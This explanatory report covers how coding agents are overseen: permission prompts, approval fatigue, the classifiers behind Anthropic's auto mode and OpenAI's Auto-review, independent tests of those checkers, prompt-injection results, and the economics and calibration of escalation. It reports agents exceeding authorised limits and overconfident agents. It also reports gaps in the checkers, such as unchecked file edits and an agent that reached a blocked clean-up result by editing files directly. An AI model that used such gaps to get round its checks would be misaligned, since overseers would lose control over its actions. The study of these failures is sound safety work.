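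A programmer can keep control of the plan without typing the code, by editing an agent's plan before the agent starts. A copilot is more useful when the plan is likely to change once the programmer sees the details. On the invoice ticket, the programmer could use a copilot to change the date function, checking each place that calls it, and then leave an agent to write the tests for customers in other time zones.

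## Approving each action, and automatic checks that replace approval

Once an agent runs the loop itself, its user must judge its actions as well as its code. Some actions, such as wiping a database, can do damage that a later code review will not show. Permission prompts can catch these actions, but they appear so often that many people stop reading them. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review instead use a second AI model to make most of these approval decisions.

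### Prompts, rules, plans and bypass

In Claude Code's Manual mode, a user can stop repeated prompts by writing an allow-rule, a pattern of commands that may run without approval. A rule can be as narrow as the single command that runs a project's tests, but one that covers every command starting with "python" allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Deny-rules block matching commands in every mode.

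Other settings change which actions need approval. One lets the agent edit files in the project without asking, while most other commands still need approval. When users approve a plan in plan mode, they choose whether to review each edit by hand or leave the rest to auto mode. Choosing auto mode can replace dozens of later approvals with one keystroke. Full bypass removes nearly all prompts, with a few exceptions such as a command to delete the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends bypass only in isolated environments.

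OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. Under the "on-request" policy, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval before going beyond it. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Most prompts are for routine commands, so these rates don't prove that people approve without reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of commands.

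Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also read the approval prompts.

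Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

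Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned approval prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

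Many people who never chose full bypass have removed prompts one rule at a time. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules for whole languages such as Python, which have much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in full bypass. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Without an automatic check, then, actions would often run unreviewed because the user has already turned off the prompt.

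### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, about thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. Part of the gap must arise because rejecting a plan is often just a way to request a revision. The user picks an option to keep planning and tells Claude what to change, so someone who likes the plan but wants one step removed counts as rejecting it. Plans are probably also wrong more often than single commands, since most commands are only steps towards a goal the user has already set.

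Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things that agents show for approval. It ranks one-line commands, the most common kind of prompt, as the least informative. For the invoice ticket, the agent might plan to change the date function everywhere, and the programmer could see from this that the monthly sales report would change.

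A plan also comes when people most want to intervene. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. A plan shows the agent's direction before any work depends on it. But it can't show every command that will follow, so it is a poor safeguard against an agent that deletes the wrong files while carrying out a sensible plan.

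### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether people notice a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run anything harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether an action may run.

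The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
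| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approval added very little to the classifier. Testers caught six of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person might contribute more if the classifier ran first, because somebody who received one prompt a day instead of fifty an hour might read it.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue would naturally explain the drop, but those who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

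The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer asked to delete a database that their team uses would have more reason to stop and would know more about what the command would destroy. The 13.6 per cent is therefore probably lower than the rate for attentive people working on their own projects, though the survey results suggest that such people are a minority. The study also does not show how many safe commands either side would have refused, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

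### How auto mode decides

When Claude wants to act in auto mode, the program goes through these steps:

1. It applies the user's rules. It blocks what a deny-rule covers and runs what a narrow allow-rule covers. It sets aside broad allow-rules, such as one for all Python commands, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project directory, with exceptions for protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.
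3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason. It then looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad action. It doesn't receive tool results either, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions, but withholding them can also hide information the classifier needs. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, and the job's owner appears only in an earlier search result, the classifier can't determine whose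 job it is.

The check starts with a fast first pass that answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking, then a second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls from its employees, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the second pass raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

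In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Under Anthropic's current rules, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to push. That message may be lost in a long session, however, so Anthropic recommends a deny-rule for anything that must never happen.

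On the invoice ticket, the command to add thirteen hours to every date in the live database would go to the classifier, which should block it as a production change nobody requested. The edit to the date function would skip the classifier, so the mistake in the sales report would go through too. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised an action, so the tests and the person who reviews the pull request still have to check whether the code is right.

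### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Codex reduces the number of decisions by running routine work in a sandbox and reviewing only requests to cross its boundary. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use reported by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted the user, so OpenAI estimates that sessions stop about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

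The reviewer in Codex has more information than Claude Code's classifier. It receives relevant tool results as well as the user's messages, and can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The extra information helps it identify what a command would affect, but also exposes it to any hostile text in the tool results. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stricter stopping rule than Anthropic's, under which Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

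Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, but in Codex the user answers the prompts unless somebody selects Auto-review.

In both designs, some actions bypass the checker. In Codex these are actions inside the sandbox, and in Claude Code they are mainly edits to project files. This is safe if the sandbox contains nothing valuable, but a project directory may hold files that control something outside the directory.

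### Results from everyday use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of grade 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

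These percentages describe flagged sessions only, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. The two groups also do different work, because some engineers switch to manual approval for their riskiest tasks. That would raise the rate of harm in manual sessions even if the prompts worked well. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they are weaker evidence than the tester study.

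The evidence on output has a similar weakness. Among business customers, auto-mode users ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, but they chose auto mode themselves and may already have been keener users of agents. Extra pull requests also don't translate directly into extra releases, as Demirer and colleagues found with code completion. The gain in uninterrupted time is easier to attribute to auto mode. According to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

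### Independent tests

Outside researchers found much higher error rates on tasks where the user's request leaves the limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 such tasks, for example a request to clear out old files that doesn't say whose files the agent may delete. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly.

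In November Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products, including the open-source Qwen Code. The table sets both studies beside the vendors' own results:

| Test | Product | Bad actions stopped | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tester study | Claude Code | 89% | Not measured |
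| Anthropic, internal use | Claude Code | 83% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, internal tests | Codex | 90% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Code | 19% overall, 30% of those the classifier reviewed | 32% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 46% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 7% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 20% | 31% |

On the ambiguous tasks, the checkers barely distinguished good actions from bad ones. Codex blocked 7 per cent of the bad actions and 10 per cent of the acceptable ones. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates for any of the three products. The samples were small and the decisions were inconsistent. Claude Code's checker reviewed the same 24 bad actions three times and approved 13, then 10, then 16 of them.

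The vendors' results can still be accurate for ordinary work, where most requests are clearer and most actions are harmless. The independent tests deliberately focus on hard cases, and they show that a low rate of false blocks in everyday use doesn't carry over to vague requests about shared systems.

Yang and colleagues also tested a stronger checking model, which didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code it cut the misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to complete its reviews and the program treats a refusal as a block. The main difficulty was missing information, since 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that the agent could delete only that user's files.

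Once the researchers added one sentence stating the limits, the checkers missed between 8 and 26 per cent of those actions, down from between 67 and 92 per cent, and blocked fewer acceptable ones. The agents improved even more, and in 384 new runs with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside them. The researchers wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so real users, who may forget a restriction or get one wrong, should expect smaller improvements.

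People might do better than a classifier in these cases, because users often know which files are theirs without having said so. Neither study measured whether they do. The tester study included people, but its commands looked dangerous regardless of who owned the files. A fair comparison would use vague requests in users' own projects and count the actions that users and the classifier each wrongly refused.

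Stating the limits doesn't fix every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. In most of its explanations, the reviewer cited the action being small or reversible. A team that wants its limits to hold in such cases needs a rule that blocks any poorly authorised action, whatever its risk.

### Resistance to attacks

Some failures come from prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in content that an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83 per cent succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. With the checks switched off, the rates were 0.09 per cent for Claude and 19.03 per cent for Codex. Claude's resistance in this test therefore came almost entirely from the models themselves. Auto-review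 prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against Codex.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figure may be out of date. In a separate exercise with the safety firm Apollo Research, auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

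### Where people still answer prompts

People can do much better than the testers did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those asked to approve each action stopped 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. The prompts were few and described each action in plain words, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Unrequested actions were also far more common than in real use, which may have kept people alert.

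A second group had a model approve routine actions and answered ten prompts instead of 18. They stopped 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, so fewer prompts saved effort but did not make people more selective. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and stopped even fewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan's results suggest that allow-rules and deny-rules help only when people are willing to commit to them.

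Companies that use auto mode mostly keep manual approval for particular kinds of action. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, whether right or wrong. One of its engineers told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner has stopped auto mode from approving Slack messages and emails. Anthropic also recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

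## When handing a decision to a person pays

Companies that keep manual approval for production systems or outgoing emails lose time whenever the agent stops, but they expect the person to prevent some damage. Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how often the person would notice it.

### The escalation rule

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *h* the share of wrong actions that the person catches, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, somebody pays *c*, and the errors that the person misses still cost *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* on average. Asking is cheaper when

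*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

so the agent should escalate once *p* exceeds *c* ÷ (*h* × *L*).

Suppose asking a person costs $5 (five minutes at $60 an hour) and an error costs $500. If the person catches every error, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5 ÷ 500, or 1 per cent. If the person catches only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, that threshold rises to about 7.4 per cent. For an action with a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the first reviewer saves $15 on average and the second about $2, so only the first is worth the $5. A team with inattentive reviewers should ask them less often or find a way to help them catch more errors.

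The cost of asking a person is easy to underestimate. *LLM Performance Predictors*, a 2026 paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly rate, which leaves out any delay while the agent waits. The rule also leaves out the cost of reviewers rejecting good actions. If the careful reviewer wrongly rejected 2 per cent of them and each wrong rejection cost $50 in repeated work, the threshold would rise from 1 to about 1.2 per cent.

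The calculation changes if the helper takes over the job instead of checking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for an agent that can hand its task to a more capable one. With the same costs and a helper that succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the agent should hand over when its own chance of success is below 96 per cent. If finishing the task would cost the agent another $10 in computing, the threshold rises to 98 per cent, so even an agent slightly more reliable than its helper should hand over.

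Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of a rejection set to a fraction of that. The system should reject a case when the probability that its best answer is correct is no higher than 1 minus the cost of rejection. If a rejection costs $5 and an error costs $500, the cost of rejection is 0.01, so the system rejects when that probability is 99 per cent or lower. This matches the rule above when the person catches every error.

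Chow's rule doesn't require an exact probability, only an estimate that falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the penalty for rejection is 0.2, a system can go ahead with an answer that is known to be more than 80 per cent likely to be right, without determining whether the figure is 88 or 96. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

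### Where the probability comes from

The confidence estimate that needs the least computation uses token probabilities, which the model already computes as it writes. These depend on the wording, so a long correct answer can score lower than a short wrong one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoided this by having the model choose among lettered options and using the probability of each letter. Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is right and measure the probability of "yes". On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that asking this directly after the answer worked about as well as asking it in a new prompt, and required processing 88 per cent fewer extra tokens.

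Further training can make token probabilities misleading. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent. Afterward, in two test environments, its token probabilities tended to indicate more confidence during failing attempts than successful ones.

Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage takes only a few extra tokens and works with almost any model. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give close to maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

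Checking whether repeated answers agree takes far more computation, because the model has to do the work many times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28 per cent of such cases. Both models are now old, but the weakness is general. If the invoice ticket doesn't mention that the sales report needs London dates, fifty runs of an agent could all break the report in the same way.

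A separate model can check the finished work, but this requires another model run. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times, then asked several models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded for each task. Random picks would have succeeded 42 per cent of the time, and a perfect checker's picks 85 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54 per cent when checking its own attempts, and the much stronger GLM-5.2 reached 65 per cent. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

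Low confidence is also a better sign of some problems than others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is new. The invoice ticket is ambiguous because it doesn't give a time zone, and a good confidence estimate should drop in response. An agent working on an unfamiliar billing system may be confident and wrong, so a team might send every first action on a new system to a person.

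### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. This invented example covers 200 actions:

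| Average confidence | Actions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| All | 200 | 144 | 72% | | 11.5 points, or 0.115 |

The error matters most in the bottom bin. The agent puts the risk at 5 per cent, below the 7.4 per cent at which asking the inattentive reviewer starts to pay, so it doesn't ask. The real risk is 20 per cent, and asking would prevent $13.60 of expected loss for $5.

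A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for escalation. If this agent gave 72 per cent for every action, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell which actions to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

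Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A team with a record of past outcomes can learn that a stated confidence of 95 per cent means 80 per cent in practice, and correct for it. This doesn't improve discrimination, because the actions stay in the same order of confidence.

### How well agents predict their own success

In recent measurements, agents were overconfident, often by a wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct. Suvarna and colleagues asked for an estimate before any work began. For their models, the estimates in the table are the actual success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

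| Model | Study | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Kaddour and colleagues | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kaddour and colleagues | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kaddour and colleagues | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Suvarna and colleagues | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | about 80% | 42% |

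The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the table can't show whether newer models are better calibrated. Labs have also released stronger models since.

The agents' confidence estimates were also poor at separating good changes from bad ones. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made after the work was finished had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the difference could be due to chance. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and raised the price from $0.23 to $0.52 a task. The extra 29 cents is small next to a $5 question, but the instruction lowered this model's confidence on good and bad changes alike. Statistically correcting the ordinary estimates, with no instruction to look for bugs, reduced the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the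 instruction lowered confidence more on bad changes, which is more useful, but the samples were too small to be sure.

Agents don't reliably notice midway that a task is going wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Claude usually became less confident as they worked, but by about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, while most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at telling success from failure.

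Barkan and colleagues also offered each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could complete about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

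Models escalate much less consistently when they aren't told the costs of errors and escalation. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as predicting hotel cancellations, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. Even within one model family, it ranged from about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 per cent. A team should therefore state the costs in the agent's instructions, test how often the agent escalates, and repeat the test whenever the team changes models.

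Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the final outcome of simulated household tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The agent mainly learned to recognise tasks it would fail, and it still struggled to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an estimate is more useful for deciding which tickets to give an agent than for deciding when to interrupt it.

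### How much to leave to the agent

With even a weak confidence estimate, a team can choose between automating more cases and making fewer mistakes. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) call the share of cases the system handles alone its coverage, and the error rate among those cases its selective risk. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

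In the invented example, an agent that acts alone only at 95 per cent confidence handles half the actions and gets 20 per cent of those wrong. Letting it also act at 80 per cent confidence raises coverage to 80 per cent of actions and the error rate to 23.75 per cent. If it handles every action, the error rate is 28 per cent. With a useless confidence estimate, the error rate would be 28 per cent at any level of coverage. A confidence cut-off, such as the one Meta uses for merging code changes, sets one combination of coverage and error rate.

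The average error rate can suggest the wrong cut-off. If an error costs $20, asking costs $5 and the person catches every error, asking is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is above 25 per cent. Suppose the agent acts alone on the 80 per cent of actions it is most confident about. Good results in the most confident group keep its average error rate at 23.75 per cent, but the least confident group in that 80 per cent is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so those actions should go to a person.

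### Learning when the person does better

The escalation rule treats *h* as one number, but people are better at catching some errors than others. An accountant would probably notice an invoice in the wrong month and miss a fault in the code that prints it. If the agent is equally unsure about both, it should ask the accountant only about the month.

In learning to defer, developers train a model to make this distinction. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), and Mozannar and Sontag gave a practical way to train such a model in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The model can output "defer" as well as its ordinary answers. The training data include the expert's decisions and the correct answers, and training rewards the model for deferring when the expert was right, so it can concentrate on cases that the expert finds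 difficult. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their training objective is consistent, which means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best combination of model and expert.

Training a model to choose when to hand a decision to an expert requires a record of the expert's decisions on similar cases, and it assumes that the quality of those decisions won't change. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, so a model trained on a fresh reviewer's decisions would overestimate how well a tired reviewer decides.

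### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even when a model's confidence is poorly calibrated. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it works like this:

1. The language model writes several possible actions, such as using the plastic bowl or the metal one. The system adds "an option not listed here".
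2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option above a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses.

The system sets the cut-off using about 400 practice scenarios with known correct answers. For a target success rate of 85 per cent, it chooses a cut-off that would have kept the correct option in slightly more than 85 per cent of those scenarios. Suppose the cut-off is 20 per cent. If the plastic bowl gets 55 per cent and the metal bowl 35, both remain and the robot asks. If they get 85 and 10, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot uses it without asking.

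With a worse model, the guarantee still holds, but the robot has to ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with an 85 per cent success target, the planner needed help in 67 per cent of scenarios with Google's PaLM 2 and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step in each. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a 75 per cent target, the robot succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without help, but it asked for help in 92 per cent of the trials.

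The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- New scenarios come from the same mix as the practice ones.
- The person always answers correctly.
- The text given to the model describes the scene accurately.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action.

The guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry out a plan. In the kitchen, the plan was right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guaranteed rate is also an average, so a rare kind of task could fail much more often.

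The assumption that new cases resemble the practice ones is especially likely to fail for software agents, because teams change models, tools and code all the time. Other agents can also break it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a guarantee calibrated on a model working alone can fail once the model reads other agents' answers, even if the questions stay the same.

### Why long tasks are harder

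Small risks add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and the steps are independent, all *t* steps succeed with probability *s*ᵗ. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes a 20-step task 82 per cent of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. To complete 20 steps 99 per cent of the time, it would need 99.95 per cent reliability at each step.

An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), multiplying the confidence of each step can therefore overestimate the chance of success if the agent is overconfident about individual steps, or underestimate it if steps tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying also doesn't account for the fact that agents can correct their own mistakes.

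Earlier errors can make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, models made more mistakes on later steps. Planted errors didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

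When a person should check an agent's work depends partly on how its risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human. If so, an agent that completes tasks of a given length half the time would complete tasks about a third as long 80 per cent of the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, which would favour checking early. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing tasks of different lengths can't show that it falls. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks that remain are easier, and the risk appears to fall even if it is constant within each task.

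The same calculation applies when choosing whether to ask at every step or once at the end. Suppose each of twenty steps has a 1 per cent chance of an error that spoils the task and costs $500. Asking about every step would cost $100, more than the expected loss of $91. A half-hour review of the finished work would cost $30 at the same hourly rate, and would pay for itself if the reviewer caught at least a third of the bad results. A final review works only for errors the team can still undo, which rules out commands such as deleting live data.

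## How deployed agents ask questions and hand over work

An agent can stop partway through a task and hand a single decision to a person, instead of asking at every step or waiting for a final review. For this to work, something has to trigger the stop, the right person has to receive a message they can act on, and the agent has to use the answer to resume work.

### What makes an agent stop

Uncertainty is only one of several triggers. The invoice ticket could produce all of these:

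| Trigger | Example | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The ticket doesn't say which time zone is right | A decision |
| Missing access | The agent has no password for the test database | The password |
| Consequential action | The agent wants to change dates in the live database | Approval or refusal |
| Repeated failure | The same test has failed after five attempts | A diagnosis, or an instruction to give up |
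| Policy rule | The firm requires a person to approve any change to tax records | Approval, however confident the agent is |

The program around the model can enforce some of these triggers by itself. It can count failed tests or compare a command with a list, but it can't detect that a ticket has two possible meanings. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a database of agents hosted at MIT, for example, lists fixed permission requirements for particular actions but says only that the agent asks for clarification "as needed".

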